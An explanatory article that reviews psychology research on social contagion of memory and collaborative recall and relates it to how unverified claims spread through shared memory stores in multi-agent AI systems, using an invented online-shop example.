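# Social contagion of memory and shared memory stores in multi-agent systems

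## What memory means for people and for AI agents

Social contagion of memory is the spread of a detail from one person's report into another person's later memory of the same event. For example, a witness who saw a grey car may hear another witness mention a blue one, and a month later remember the car as blue. Systems made of several AI agents have a similar weakness. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. Developers can give a group of agents a shared memory store, a database or set of files that they all read and write and that lasts beyond any one session. When one agent writes a guess into the store, the others can later read it and treat it as fact.

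In a multi-agent system, one agent's unchecked claim can become what every agent "remembers". Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. Whether their findings apply to agents depends on what remembering consists of in each case, and people and agents remember quite differently.

### How people remember

The usual account divides remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. The encyclopedia entry *Memory* (Andonovski and Michaelian, 2025) defines encoding as taking in information and turning it into a form fit for storage. Storage keeps the information over time and includes consolidation, which makes a memory trace stronger and more stable. Retrieval brings the information back. The stages overlap and affect one another, so it is often hard to tell at which stage an error arose.

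Some errors arise when a memory is first formed, because people notice only a few of the details in front of them and recode those into something that makes sense to them. Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* describes a 1977 experiment in which people heard that a karate champion "hit" a cinder block and later tended to remember that the champion broke it. The sentence does not imply that, but most listeners would guess it, and the guess entered memory in place of the words. In another experiment, people heard a list of fifteen words that included *door*, *glass*, *pane* and *curtain*. On a later test they correctly recognised 72% of the words from the list, but they also "recognised" *window*, which was not on it, 84% of the time.

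People experience such errors as memories rather than guesses. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) describes a 1995 study with lists of this kind, in which participants were as confident about the false words as about the real ones. They were also as likely to say that they specifically remembered the false words, rather than just finding them familiar.

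Retrieval also adds material to a memory. According to Schacter and colleagues, the brain stores an experience as a pattern of features spread over many regions, with no complete copy anywhere. A cue reactivates some of the features and the activation spreads to the rest, which they call pattern completion. Schacter compared the process to assembling a jigsaw puzzle from fragments in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. General knowledge and present beliefs fill in whatever is missing. Noba gives the example of a witness to a bar fight who doesn't remember who pushed first, but remembers that one of the men had held a door open. The witness may end up "remembering" that the other man started it.

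The idea that memory is a reconstruction goes back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had English readers retell a Native American story, "War of the Ghosts". They reordered events, added causal links that seemed missing, and dropped what did not fit their expectations. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, repeated his design with automated measures of how much a story changes. Participants retold a story on five consecutive days. Every story became more stable with retelling, but stories with a familiar, coherent structure changed less, and different people's versions of them were more alike. So two people's accounts can agree partly because both expect the same kind of story, even if they have never spoken to each other. Brown, Kouri and Hirst (2012), in *Memory's Malleability*, likewise trace some of a community's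 shared memories to the schooling, books and experiences its members have in common.

Human memory can still be mostly accurate. In *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020), younger and older adults had real experiences that the researchers could verify, then recalled them freely days to years later. Between 93% and 95% of the details they reported were correct. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they reported at best about a quarter of what had happened, so the main failure was forgetting. The word lists, by contrast, are designed to provoke errors. As *Why might animals remember?* puts it, "reconstruction and unreliability are not the same thing." The high accuracy in free recall doesn't show how memory fares when somebody else supplies a wrong detail, because people recalling freely choose what to report.

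### How people judge where a memory came from

A person can remember something but forget where it came from. Source monitoring is the process of deciding whether a remembered item was seen, heard from someone, or inferred. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most later research uses. Its central claim is that people infer a memory's source from the memory's qualities, because the memory carries no label giving its source. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio (*Monitoring what is real*).

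Memories of things perceived tend to contain more detail about colour, sound, place and time than memories of things imagined, which tend to contain more traces of mental effort, such as forming the image. The two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe two ways of judging where a memory came from. The fast way relies on the memory's overall feel. The slow way looks for further evidence, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People mostly use the fast way, and turn to the slow one when a mistake would have serious consequences.

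Schacter and colleagues explain how people lose track of where a memory came from. When the brain encodes an episode, it has to bind the episode's features together. If the binding is weak, a person later retrieves fragments without knowing how or when they got them. Even a well-bound memory may lack any feature that would identify its source.

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget described a false memory of his own, in an account that Noba reprints. Until he was about 15, he believed that a man had tried to kidnap him from his pram in his second year and that his nurse had fought the man off. He remembered the scratches on her face. Then the nurse wrote to his parents to confess that she had made the story up and to return the watch they had given her as a reward. Piaget concluded that he had heard the story as a child and turned it into a visual memory. Long after her confession,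 he could still see the scene "most clearly". This is one man's anecdote, but it fits the framework closely. The memory had the sensory detail that normally marks something seen, so he took it for something he had seen.

People can also name a source for something that never happened. In an experiment by Mather and others that Schacter and colleagues describe, different speakers read out different word lists. Participants were willing to name a speaker for most of the words they falsely recognised, although no speaker had said them.

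More careful checking helps only when true and false memories differ in a way that the person checking can use. Dodson and Johnson found in 1993 that when a test asked students about the source of their memories, they were less likely to claim they had seen a picture of an object they had only read about. In two of the word-list studies, though, close scrutiny made no difference when the related words came in a single block. The true memories contained slightly more detail about how the words had sounded, but participants could not use it.

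Memory mistakes can spread from one person to another through conversation. Experiments on social contagion show that people can later remember seeing a detail they only heard about from someone else.

### What an agent has instead

A language model holds its general knowledge in its weights, the numbers set during training. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that developers cannot update these weights quickly. If an agent discovers on Monday that a server has moved, its weights will not contain that fact on Tuesday.

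An AI agent has a context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. The window holds the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Its length is limited, and each new session starts with a new window. Anything that has to last longer goes into files or a database outside the model, and software later copies the relevant passages back into the window. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) compares this to human memory, treating the context window as working memory and the weights together with outside retrieval as long-term memory.

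Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice of action as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent observes at that moment, m is what it has retrieved from memory, Q is the task, and π is the policy, meaning the model's way of turning those inputs into an action. Retrieval picks m out of the whole store, with the help of o and Q. Two things follow. A claim that sits in the store but never turns up in m has no effect on what the agent does. And m stands beside o as an input of the same standing, so a sentence from the store can steer an action just as a fresh observation can.

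An agent's memory also differs from the fixed collections of documents that many systems let a model search, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hu and colleagues, the difference is that an agent's memory keeps growing from the agent's own actions and the feedback on them. Because agents write to the same collection they read, their mistakes can end up in it.

*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* describes an old philosophical picture, the "xerox model", on which remembering reproduces an earlier thought exactly. Scientific findings about human memory conflict with this picture, but it fits a memory store kept as a text file fairly well, since the text stays the same unless it is edited. Reconstruction happens when a model selects and words what goes into the file, and again when a model later interprets it.

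The larger difference is that a store can label each entry with its origin, giving the author, date and supporting evidence, while a human memory has no such label. The label helps only if it reaches the context window and the model uses it, and there are reasons to doubt that this will happen. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), models take in all their input as one continuous sequence of text and cannot reliably tell where a passage came from once several sources share the window. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its title from the psychologists' term for telling the perceived from the imagined, warns that a model that cannot tell its own output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

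When a person forgets where a memory came from, its vividness can still help them infer the source. Plain text gives an agent little to infer from. For example, the sentence "the payment service times out after 30 seconds" looks the same whether its writer measured the delay or guessed it.

### When a claim counts as established

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Four agents look after an online shop. The first investigates some failed payments, sees that two stopped after about 30 seconds, and writes in the shared store, "The payment service probably times out after 30 seconds."

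That entry is a **record**, the unit of which a shared store consists.

**Consolidation** means summarising or merging past material into shorter records. For example, a nightly job might merge the note with nine others into "Payments: cards only, 30-second timeout", losing the word "probably". In people, the term traditionally means the stabilising of a memory over time. But *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time* reports a shift among researchers towards the view that human consolidation also makes specific memories more general, which brings the two senses closer.

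**Provenance** is the store's record of where a claim came from, including who wrote it and on what evidence. Here it might read "agent 1, 3 March, from two failed payments, not tested".

**Lineage** is the chain of copying and inference behind a record, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In the shop, it runs from two failed payments to a guess, then to a note, then to a summary. If a later record cites only the summary, its provenance stops at the summary, but its lineage still goes back to the two payments. Piaget's memory also had a lineage, from the nurse's lie through his parents' belief to the picture in his head, but he had no record of it until the letter came.

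An *established memory* is a claim that meets four conditions:

1. It persists in the store.
2. Agents other than its writer retrieve it.
3. They state it without its source or its doubts.
4. Further records or actions rest on it.

Suppose first that nobody ever reads the note. It then meets only the first condition, even if the guess is wrong and even if the first agent had left out the "probably". Counting the false statements in a store is therefore a poor way to measure what its agents "remember", although a later search can still return a record that has gone unread for months.

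Now suppose that the other three agents build on the merged record. The second retrieves it and sets the checkout page to time out after 25 seconds. The third writes in the staff handbook that the payment company cuts off every transaction at 30 seconds. The fourth reads a complaint from a customer whose payment failed after 50 seconds, which is the only evidence against the record, and closes the complaint as impossible. All four conditions hold, and no agent has tested the timeout.

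The third condition separates an established claim from a guess in wide use. Suppose each of the three agents had written "agent 1's guess from two failed payments, untested" beside its decision. The same setting, handbook entry and closed complaint would rest on the claim, but it would still be a guess, and anyone who opened the handbook could see what to check. The definition does not depend on whether the claim is true. Even if the service really does cut off at 30 seconds, the claim became established in the same way, so a fifth agent learns nothing about whether to believe it from the fact that it is established.

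## How one person's mistake enters another person's memory

Most laboratory work on social contagion of memory uses a procedure that Roediger, Meade and Bergman introduced in 2001. *Social Contagion of Memory in Young and Older Adults* (Davis, 2011) describes it as a hybrid of two older kinds of experiment. In one, researchers show people an event and later give them a written account of it that contains a false detail. In the other, which Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s, people answer an easy question after others in the room have given a wrong answer aloud.

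The written accounts in the older memory experiments were detailed and credible, so participants had good reason to believe them. Roediger and colleagues wanted the error to come from someone whose memory seemed no better than the participant's own.

### The household scenes

A participant and a stranger look together at photographs of six household scenes, including a kitchen, a bathroom and a toolbox. The stranger seems to be another student but is a confederate who follows the researchers' script. Some participants see each scene for 15 seconds and others for 60. The two people then take turns recalling objects, and the confederate occasionally names one that was not in the scene. Some of these absent objects are ones almost anyone would expect, such as a toaster in a kitchen, while others are less obvious, such as oven mitts. After a short delay, the participant, now alone, lists everything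 they remember from each scene.

Participants listed the absent objects more often when the confederate had named them than when nobody had. The comparison is necessary because people sometimes remember a toaster in a kitchen that had none, even when nobody has suggested it. The effect was larger after 15 seconds of viewing than after 60, and larger for toasters than for oven mitts. Both differences make sense if people infer where a memory came from. After a shorter viewing, they remember less of the kitchen to check a suggestion against, and a suggested toaster is easier to mistake for something they saw than a suggested oven mitt is.

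How often people falsely remember an object that was absent from a scene depends heavily on how many times they encounter it. Huff, Davis and Meade (2013), in *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, showed 72 students the same kind of scenes for 15 seconds each. The students then read recall sheets supposedly filled in by five earlier participants, which took the place of a confederate. They circled the objects they found pleasant, which made them attend to every item. The researchers had planted each absent object on none, one or four of the five sheets. Finally, the students listed what they remembered from the photographs.

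| Sheets naming the absent object | Highly expected objects recalled | Less expected objects recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 3% |
| One | 22% | 7% |
| Four | 40% | 39% |

A single mention increased false recall much more for expected objects than for unexpected ones, but after four mentions it no longer mattered whether an object was expected. The students recalled only about a third of the objects in the photographs, so an absent object that four strangers had listed was more likely to appear in their answers than the average real one. That comparison is a little unfair, because probably many of the real objects weren't mentioned on any sheet. In a second experiment, with 72 students in Calgary, false recall was lower but rose in the same way, from 3% with no suggestion to 12% after one and 27% after four.

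### Partners who exist only on paper

The students in these experiments adopted errors from people they had never met. In *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021) kept the turn-taking but replaced the partner with cards. Twenty adults aged 60 to 88 named objects from the scenes, and between their turns the experimenter showed them cards with answers that supposedly came from an earlier participant. The researchers compared them with 20 younger adults who had gone through the same procedure.

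Both groups later recalled absent objects more often if the objects had appeared on the cards. False memories of expected objects again spread more easily. The older adults recalled fewer of the real objects than the younger ones, 31% against 45%, but they were not significantly more susceptible to the cards. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, as Carnero-Sierra and Menor acknowledge. Davis, who used live confederates, also found older adults no more susceptible than younger ones.

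Viewing time did not affect false recall in the card experiment. Carnero-Sierra and Menor report that in the earlier study of the younger adults, brief viewing increased contagion from a live partner but not from a written one. The evidence for live partners is also mixed, since Meade and Roediger found no difference between 5 and 15 seconds of viewing. The advantage of a long look at the scene, which appeared in the original experiment, may hold only under some conditions.

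In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), Meade and Roediger compared a real confederate with a simulated one who never appeared in the laboratory. According to Davis, the two were equally effective when participants listed what they remembered. When participants had to say where each object came from, the real confederate led more of them to place absent objects in the scene. Bodner, Musch and Azad (2009) found no such gap between people who heard a partner's wrong answers and people who read them. But their readers still took the test in pairs, so the study did not include an absent partner like Meade and Roediger's.

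The written versions of the experiment are the closest human comparison to AI agents, because an agent that reads a shared store also sees only text. They show that an error can spread between people who cannot see or hear each other and have no chance of being embarrassed. A live partner may still add to the effect.

### Witnesses who saw different films

A scripted confederate lets researchers control what the participant hears, but makes the conversation rather artificial. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) used pairs of real witnesses instead. Each witness watched a film of what seemed to be the same event, but from a different angle, so each saw details the other could not have seen. Some pairs then discussed the event, and afterwards every witness recalled it alone. Of the witnesses who had discussed the event, 71% reported at least one detail they had picked up from the other person.

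Other researchers have shown two witnesses different details on the same screen. In a technique Davis describes, the witnesses sit side by side and wear special glasses that hide or reveal certain details, so neither has any reason to suspect that the other saw something else.

The film experiments resemble real eyewitness cases more closely than the household scenes do, but they are harder to interpret. Davis notes that the two film versions typically contradict each other, whereas a confederate's toaster only adds to the scene. Someone who saw a green car and hears about a blue one may notice the conflict and reject the suggestion, but someone who hears about a toaster has no specific memory that contradicts it. The number of false suggestions also varies from pair to pair, because real witnesses choose what to mention. Most of these experiments never asked participants where their memories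 came from, so a figure like 71% measures how often witnesses' reports changed, which may differ from how often their memories changed.

### Going along, trusting and remembering

A participant may report a toaster that only their partner mentioned for one of three reasons, a distinction Davis takes from Wright and colleagues (2009). The participant may know there was no toaster but report it anyway to avoid the awkwardness of disagreeing. Psychologists call this form of compliance normative conformity. In informative conformity, the participant may have no memory of a toaster but trust that the partner saw or remembered the kitchen better. Finally, the participant may now remember seeing a toaster.

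Memory conformity is a change in someone's memory report towards what another person has said, whether the cause is compliance, trust in the other person or a changed memory. Social contagion of memory, strictly speaking, requires that the memory itself has changed. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a witness. Questioning the witness alone should remove compliance, and evidence that the other person was unreliable should reduce misplaced trust, but neither will necessarily help a witness who sincerely remembers the false detail.

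The household-scenes experiment deals with compliance by separating the two people before the final test. The participant then has no partner to please and has instructions to list only what was in the scenes. Participants still list absent objects, so face-to-face politeness can't be the whole explanation. But a private test doesn't rule out trust, because a participant who trusts the partner's memory has just as much reason to write down "toaster" alone as in company.

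Researchers use a source test to distinguish a changed memory from trust in a partner. The test asks whether each object appeared in the scene, came from the partner, both, or neither, so people who merely took the partner's word for the toaster can say so. In the older experiments, where the false detail came from a written account, Lindsay and Johnson found in 1989 that such a test could eliminate the effect. Meade and Roediger found that it did not when the detail came from a partner. Their participants still placed suggested objects in the scenes, even though the test explicitly let them attribute the objects to the other person.

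In Huff and colleagues' first experiment, students placed an absent object in the photograph 59% of the time when four sheets had named it, and 28% of the time when no sheet had. They placed the real objects in the photographs 58% of the time, so by this measure they could not tell an object that four other people had invented from one they had seen themselves.

Almost all of the increase, however, came from students who answered "both". Students who had taken no earlier memory test attributed 26% of absent objects to the photograph alone with no suggestion, and 21% after four suggestions. The share they attributed to both the photograph and the other participants rose from 6% to 43%. The students who answered "both" remembered that other people had named the object. Some may have remembered seeing it as well. Others may have reasoned that four people were unlikely to list a toaster if there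 hadn't been one, which is a judgement about other people's reliability rather than a false memory. The source test cannot distinguish between the two.

Meade and Roediger warned some participants that the confederate's answers might induce false memories, which gave them a reason to stop trusting the confederate, but the contagion effect persisted. This suggests that trust isn't the full explanation, since people who knew an object came from an unreliable confederate could have left it out. But a warning helps only if people can tell which items came from the confederate. A participant who has forgotten who mentioned a toaster may take the warning seriously and still include it.

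Researchers can also make the partner seem less credible from the start. Kwong See and colleagues (2001) gave participants a misleading account attributed to either an 82-year-old or a 28-year-old woman. On average, the misleading details had a similar effect in both cases. But participants rated the older witness as less accurate and less reliable, and those ratings helped explain how much the misinformation influenced them. Davis used live confederates and found that suggestions from older ones affected participants' later recall less than suggestions from young ones.

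Trust is one possible explanation for this, but Davis points out that an older partner may also be more distinctive to a young student than another student would be. The student may then find it easier to remember who mentioned the toaster. In that case, the partner's age would reduce contagion mainly by improving source monitoring, not by lowering trust. Her results suggest that the reason depended on the participant's own age. Young participants seemed to discount what the older confederates said, while older participants seemed to pay less attention to it.

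Discrediting the partner after the participant has heard the error is a cleaner test than doing so beforehand. The conversation is already over, so the new information can change only how much the participant trusts what they heard, not how closely they listened.

An error that lasts for days after the conversation is unlikely to be mere politeness. According to *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, people can keep memories adopted from others for as long as seven days, even after the social influence has gone. But a delay alone does not show whether someone trusted their partner or their memory changed, because trust can turn into a changed memory. Someone who on Monday accepts a partner's claim that there was a toaster may by Friday remember the toaster but not that the partner mentioned it.

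Some evidence suggests that a partner can also produce false memories without saying anything false. In *Socially induced false memories in the absence of misinformation* (Wagner, Schlechter and Echterhoff, 2022), 54 people sat in pairs in front of a screen that showed lists of related words in three colours. Each person had to memorise the words in one colour, their partner had to memorise those in another, and nobody had to memorise those in the third. Each list left out an obvious theme word, such as "music", like the list that led people to "recognise" *window*.

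On a later test taken alone, participants wrongly recognised 48% of the missing theme words from their partner's lists and 36% of those from nobody's lists. They also claimed to remember specific details of the occasion more often for the partner's theme words (21% against 12%). Neither compliance nor trust can explain this, because nobody had asserted anything to go along with or believe. Wagner and colleagues think that people automatically pay some attention to whatever matters to their partner. Their first experiment would have encouraged this by having participants indicate whose word each one was, but a second experiment without that instruction gave the same pattern. The finding means that a false memory after shared work doesn't prove that somebody passed on a false statement. It doesn't undermine the household-scenes experiments, because the partner in those also helps recall the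 comparison scenes, but makes no mistakes on them.

### Remembering alone first

Huff and colleagues tested whether witnesses are better protected from other people's mistakes if they write down their own account first. Half of their students spent 12 minutes recalling the scenes before they read the other people's sheets, while the other half did arithmetic. The early test made no overall difference to how many absent objects the students later listed as part of the scenes.

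Taking an early recall test did help on the source test. Students who had recalled the scenes first wrongly said that 37% of the absent objects had been in the photographs, compared with 48% for those who had not. In the second experiment, where the experimenter also marked each early answer right or wrong, the figures were 34% and 45%. A third experiment skipped the final recall test before the source test. For absent objects listed on four sheets, the figures were 42% for students who had taken the early test and 67% for the others.

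One possible reason the early test helped on the source test but not with recall is that students made mistakes on the early test and then repeated them. They listed 9% of the absent objects before anyone suggested them, and those who did so usually listed the same objects again at the end. But correcting these mistakes in the second experiment did not lower false recall overall. Huff and colleagues favor the explanation that the source test directs people's attention to the details of a memory, and the early test had strengthened those details.

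The benefit of an early test may not be specific to other people's errors. In the first experiment, students who had taken the early test also wrongly remembered fewer absent objects that nobody had suggested, 24% compared with 32% for students who had not taken it. This gap did not depend reliably on the number of suggestions. An early test may make people better at judging what was in the scene.

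Abel and Bäuml, in *Social interactions can simultaneously enhance and distort memories*, found that taking a memory test alone before a discussion protected people more strongly when the conversations were real. Students in groups of three each studied 60 words, without knowing that only half of the words were the same for everyone. They then decided as a group which words they had seen, and afterwards took a test alone. Talking to the others led them to "recognise" words that only their partners had studied. Students who had also taken an individual test before the discussion made this mistake less often.

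Other experiments have found the reverse. Chan and colleagues had people watch an event, take a memory test, and then listen to a narrative with some false details. The test made them more likely to adopt the false details. The usual explanation is that a question about a particular detail draws attention to it, so people listen more closely when the narrative mentions it again. Huff and colleagues suggest that the type of error also matters, since the narratives usually replaced a detail that people had seen, while the sheets added objects to a scene. But Loftus also changed a detail in a 1977 experiment, and found that people who had first answered a question about the colour of a green car were less likely to accept a later claim that it was blue. An early individual account therefore seems worth having when people are about to compare memories, but it doesn't reliably protect against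 every kind of misleading information.

### Errors that outlast the social pressure

*Following the Crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, *Science*, 2011) reports the best-known attempt to separate public agreement from lasting change in memory. Participants watched a documentary-style film in groups of five, and three days later each answered questions about it alone. Four days after that, they answered questions again in a brain scanner. For some questions they had originally answered correctly and confidently, the screen now showed false answers attributed to the other four members of their group. A week later, the researchers told them that those answers had been random and tested them again.

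In the scanner, participants switched to the group's wrong answer on about 68% of the questions where the whole group seemed to disagree with them. On the final test, they returned to their original, correct answer in 59% of those cases and kept the error in 41%. This test was private and took place a week after the influence, following an announcement that discredited the group's answers, so participants who had only been going along with the group, or had only trusted it, had no reason to keep the error.

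The 41% is a share of the answers on which people had already given in. As a share of all questions with false group answers, it is about 28%. *Social Conformity in Autism* reports almost the same figure from a later experiment with a similar design. Once the social influence had gone, participants without autism kept their errors on 27.0% of all such questions, and autistic participants on 28.1%.

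That experiment also included questions on which the wrong answers came from a computer algorithm. Participants without autism kept 19.2% of those errors, significantly fewer than when the answers came from people. Other people's answers therefore had an effect of their own, but it accounts for only about eight percentage points. The rest could come from ordinary forgetting or from the influence of any source that seems informed. Forgetting is a particular concern because these tests usually offer two possible answers, so someone who has lost the original memory and guesses will pick the group's answer half the time.

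The scans suggest that the lasting errors began while participants were looking at the group's false answers. During that time, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social processing, was more active for errors that would later persist than for errors that participants would later correct. It was also more strongly coupled with the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories. These differences appeared even though the two kinds of error looked the same in the participants' answers that day, which is hard to explain if all the participants were merely being polite and some later stuck to their answers out of stubbornness.

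In a follow-up article, *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, Edelson, Dudai and colleagues examined how people correct such errors. Their model links the amygdala's influence on the hippocampus during the misleading episode to weaker later activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that they associate with correction. On this account, whether someone recovers from an error depends partly on how their brain responded when they were first misled.

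These measures are correlational, so they don't show that the amygdala caused any error to last. They also can't show whether the group's answer replaced the original memory or was stored alongside it. The behavioural results are more informative on that point. In the 59% of cases where participants returned to the right answer, the original memory was probably still available, although some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

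Inferring a motive from activity in a brain region is even more doubtful. In *Playing nice*, Deuker, Müller and colleagues (2013) used brain imaging to distinguish people who go along with the group despite knowing better from people who accept its answers as information. They expected activity in the anterior cingulate cortex when people went along knowingly, and in the hippocampus when people accepted the answers. The method depends on that assumption, and both regions are active in many other tasks. A participant's answer after the researchers have removed the pressure and discredited the source is more direct evidence of what the participant now believes.

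### When it makes sense to believe a partner

Accepting someone else's memory is often sensible, even though the word "contagion" likens it to an infection. People miss a great deal, and a partner will have noticed some of it. *Graded Effects of Social Conformity on Recognition Memory* notes that majority decisions are usually more accurate than those of individuals. In Huff and colleagues' experiment, the sheets that planted false objects in students' memories also helped them remember real ones. Students who took their first memory test after reading the sheets recalled 29% of the real objects, whereas students who took it beforehand recalled 23%. The researchers attributed the difference mostly to relearning, meaning that the sheets reminded students of things they had seen.

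A rough calculation with the students' own error rates shows how strong the case for trust can be. On the early test they recalled 23% of the objects that were in the scenes and 9% of the absent ones. Suppose that a toaster was as likely as not to be in the kitchen, that you don't remember one, and that a partner with the same kind of memory does. If you and your partner make your mistakes independently, the odds that there was a toaster are

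(0.77 / 0.91) × (0.23 / 0.09) ≈ 2.2

which is a probability of about 68%. The first fraction is small evidence against the toaster, because people fail to recall most of what they see. The second is stronger evidence in favour, because people recall real objects more than twice as often as absent ones. A participant who concludes that there probably was a toaster is reasoning well, and is wrong only because the researchers scripted the partner's mistakes.

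The calculation doesn't justify claiming to have seen the toaster. The instructions in these experiments ask for objects from the scene, and a participant who wants to be both helpful and accurate could say, "I don't remember one, but my partner does." A listener could then judge the partner's reliability separately. Once the participant remembers seeing the toaster, they can no longer give that answer, even if it was sensible to believe the partner in the first place.

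Some psychologists argue that social contagion is useful in itself. Abel (2025), in *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, sets out their argument. If memory evolved to help people deal with present problems, then taking in information from others may be worth an occasional error. Social contagion also gives a group more memories in common, which could help its members get along. Abel tested a more specific claim, that remembering together helps people make better decisions later.

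Her participants played a game for small sums with a series of faces on a screen. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one cooperated, that player lost 10 cents and the other, the cheater, gained 20. In the first round the participants had to cooperate with everyone, so they learned which faces belonged to cooperators and which to cheaters. They took part in groups of three, and only one or two members of each group saw some of the faces. They then took a memory test about the faces, with some groups discussing it together and others taking it individually. In the final round each participant chose alone whether to cooperate with each player.

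Across three experiments, discussing the faces did not improve participants' decisions, either about players they had met themselves or about players only the others had met. Discussion should have helped, because someone who had never met a particular cheater could learn about him from another member of the group and avoid losing money. Participants did use their own experience, cooperating more with players who had cooperated with them than with cheaters or strangers.

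The experiment looked for one kind of benefit in one game and did not find it, and Abel leaves open that other tasks would give a different result. Faces are hard to describe and tell apart, so the participants may not have learned enough from a brief discussion to guide a choice about money. The experiment also measured what people did, whereas most contagion experiments measure what people report, and people may write down a memory on a recall sheet that they would not bet on.

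## What happens to errors when groups remember together

In the household-scenes experiments, the researchers chose the false objects, and the confederate never took one back. Members of ordinary groups make their own mistakes and can object to each other's. Psychologists study such groups through collaborative recall, in which two or more people recall the same material together. A group may end up with more or fewer errors than its members would have made alone, depending largely on whether they can discuss what they remember and whether they all tend to make the same mistake.

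### How researchers score a group

Three people will nearly always remember more than one person does, so comparing a group with a single person reveals little about the effect of working together. Researchers instead compare the group with a nominal group of the same number of people, each recalling alone. They merge these people's lists and count each item once.

Suppose three people study ten words, A to J, and recall them alone. Ana recalls A, B, C, D and E; Ben recalls A, C, F and G; and Carla recalls B, C, F and H. Together their lists contain eight different words, A to H, which is the score of the "nominal group". Three other people study the same words and recall six by working together. That is one more than Ana, who recalled the most alone, but two fewer than the nominal group. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

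Merging people's answers also adds up their errors. If Ana, Ben and Carla each write down a different wrong word, the nominal group has three errors, although each person made only one. A working group can therefore make fewer errors than a nominal group and still make more than the average person. To interpret a finding that groups make fewer errors, readers need to know whether the comparison was with nominal groups or with individuals.

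Weldon and Bellinger first demonstrated collaborative inhibition in 1997. Their groups of three recalled more than individuals but less than the combined recall of three people working alone, as *Collaborative encoding with a new categorization task* describes. Marion and Thorley later combined many such experiments on groups of two to four. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated the effect at slightly more than half a standard deviation, according to *Memory transmission in small groups and large networks* (Gates, Suchow and Griffiths, 2021).

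The leading explanation is retrieval disruption, which Basden and colleagues proposed in 1997. People organise material in their own way as they learn it, and later recall it by following that organisation. If Ana linked her words into a story, she loses her place when Ben calls out a word from the end of it.

If this is right, the effect should disappear when the members of a group have organised the material in the same way. Gates and colleagues cite two experiments in which it did, one with experts recalling material from their own field and one with people who had studied the items in a similar order. The disruption also occurs without a partner, since people who receive some words from a list as hints tend to recall fewer of the others. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* connects this effect with collaborative inhibition. Social causes such as laziness probably matter less. Guynn (2024),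 in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, reports a consensus that cognitive causes play the larger part.

When collaborative inhibition keeps people from recalling details, errors can also go unnoticed. If Ana loses track of what she was recalling and never mentions that the thief wore boots, nobody will notice a conflict when Ben says the thief wore sports shoes.

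### Partners who correct and partners who mislead

Working groups often report fewer false details than nominal groups. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* (Kensinger, Choi and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of three recalled fewer incorrect details of an emotional film clip than people working alone, but also fewer correct ones. This doesn't show that group members corrected each other, because a group that says less will also make fewer mistakes.

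In a fairer test, everyone judges the same statements. Saraiva and Garrido (2024), in *Misinformation in social interaction*, showed 312 people a silent three-minute film of a bank robbery and had each of them write down what they remembered. The participants then judged 32 statements about the film, half of them false. One false statement was that the thief wore sports shoes, when he had worn boots.

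A third of the participants judged the statements alone. Another third worked in pairs and discussed each statement until they agreed. The rest also worked in pairs, but took turns answering aloud and could not comment on each other's answers. Both partners had to write down every answer. Finally, everyone recalled the film alone.

| How participants judged the statements | True statements accepted (of 16) | False statements accepted (of 16) | False details later recalled alone |
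|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs, with discussion | 13.1 | 5.8 | 4% |
| Alone | 12.6 | 6.9 | 6% |
| In pairs, taking turns | 12.4 | 7.3 | 8% |

Pairs who discussed the statements accepted significantly fewer false ones than people who took turns or worked alone. They accepted at least as many true statements as the other groups, so they were not simply rejecting everything. In the final recall, they reported half as many false details as people who had taken turns. They also reported fewer than people who had worked alone, but that difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

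Psychologists have proposed two reasons why taking turns leads to more errors. It prevents partners from correcting each other, and it puts people under pressure to say something when their turn comes, so they may offer words they are unsure of. Saraiva and Garrido included people working alone partly to separate these explanations. If correction matters, pairs who discuss their answers should make fewer errors than individuals, and if pressure matters, pairs who take turns should make more. Only the first difference was significant. But this was a weak test of pressure, because answering "true" or "false" is much easier than producing a new word. In the turn-taking pairs, one person answered each statement, so it is unsurprising that they did about as well as individuals.

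The researchers' figures also give a rough estimate of how much the discussion corrected. They randomly paired the people who had worked alone and counted the false statements that at least one member of each pair had accepted, which averaged 10.6 per pair. Since each person accepted 6.9 on average, both members must have accepted the same false statement about 3.2 times (6.9 + 6.9 − 10.6). For the rest, one member had the right answer and could have objected.

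If one person's objection had always been enough to reject a statement, discussing pairs would have accepted about 3.2 false statements instead of 5.8. People with the right answer evidently often gave way or kept quiet. But that rule would also have reduced the number of true statements accepted from 13.1 to about 10.1 out of 16. Overall, the pairs made 23.4 correct judgements out of 32 through discussion, and would have made 22.9 under the rule. They seem to have been reasonably good at telling when to listen to an objection.

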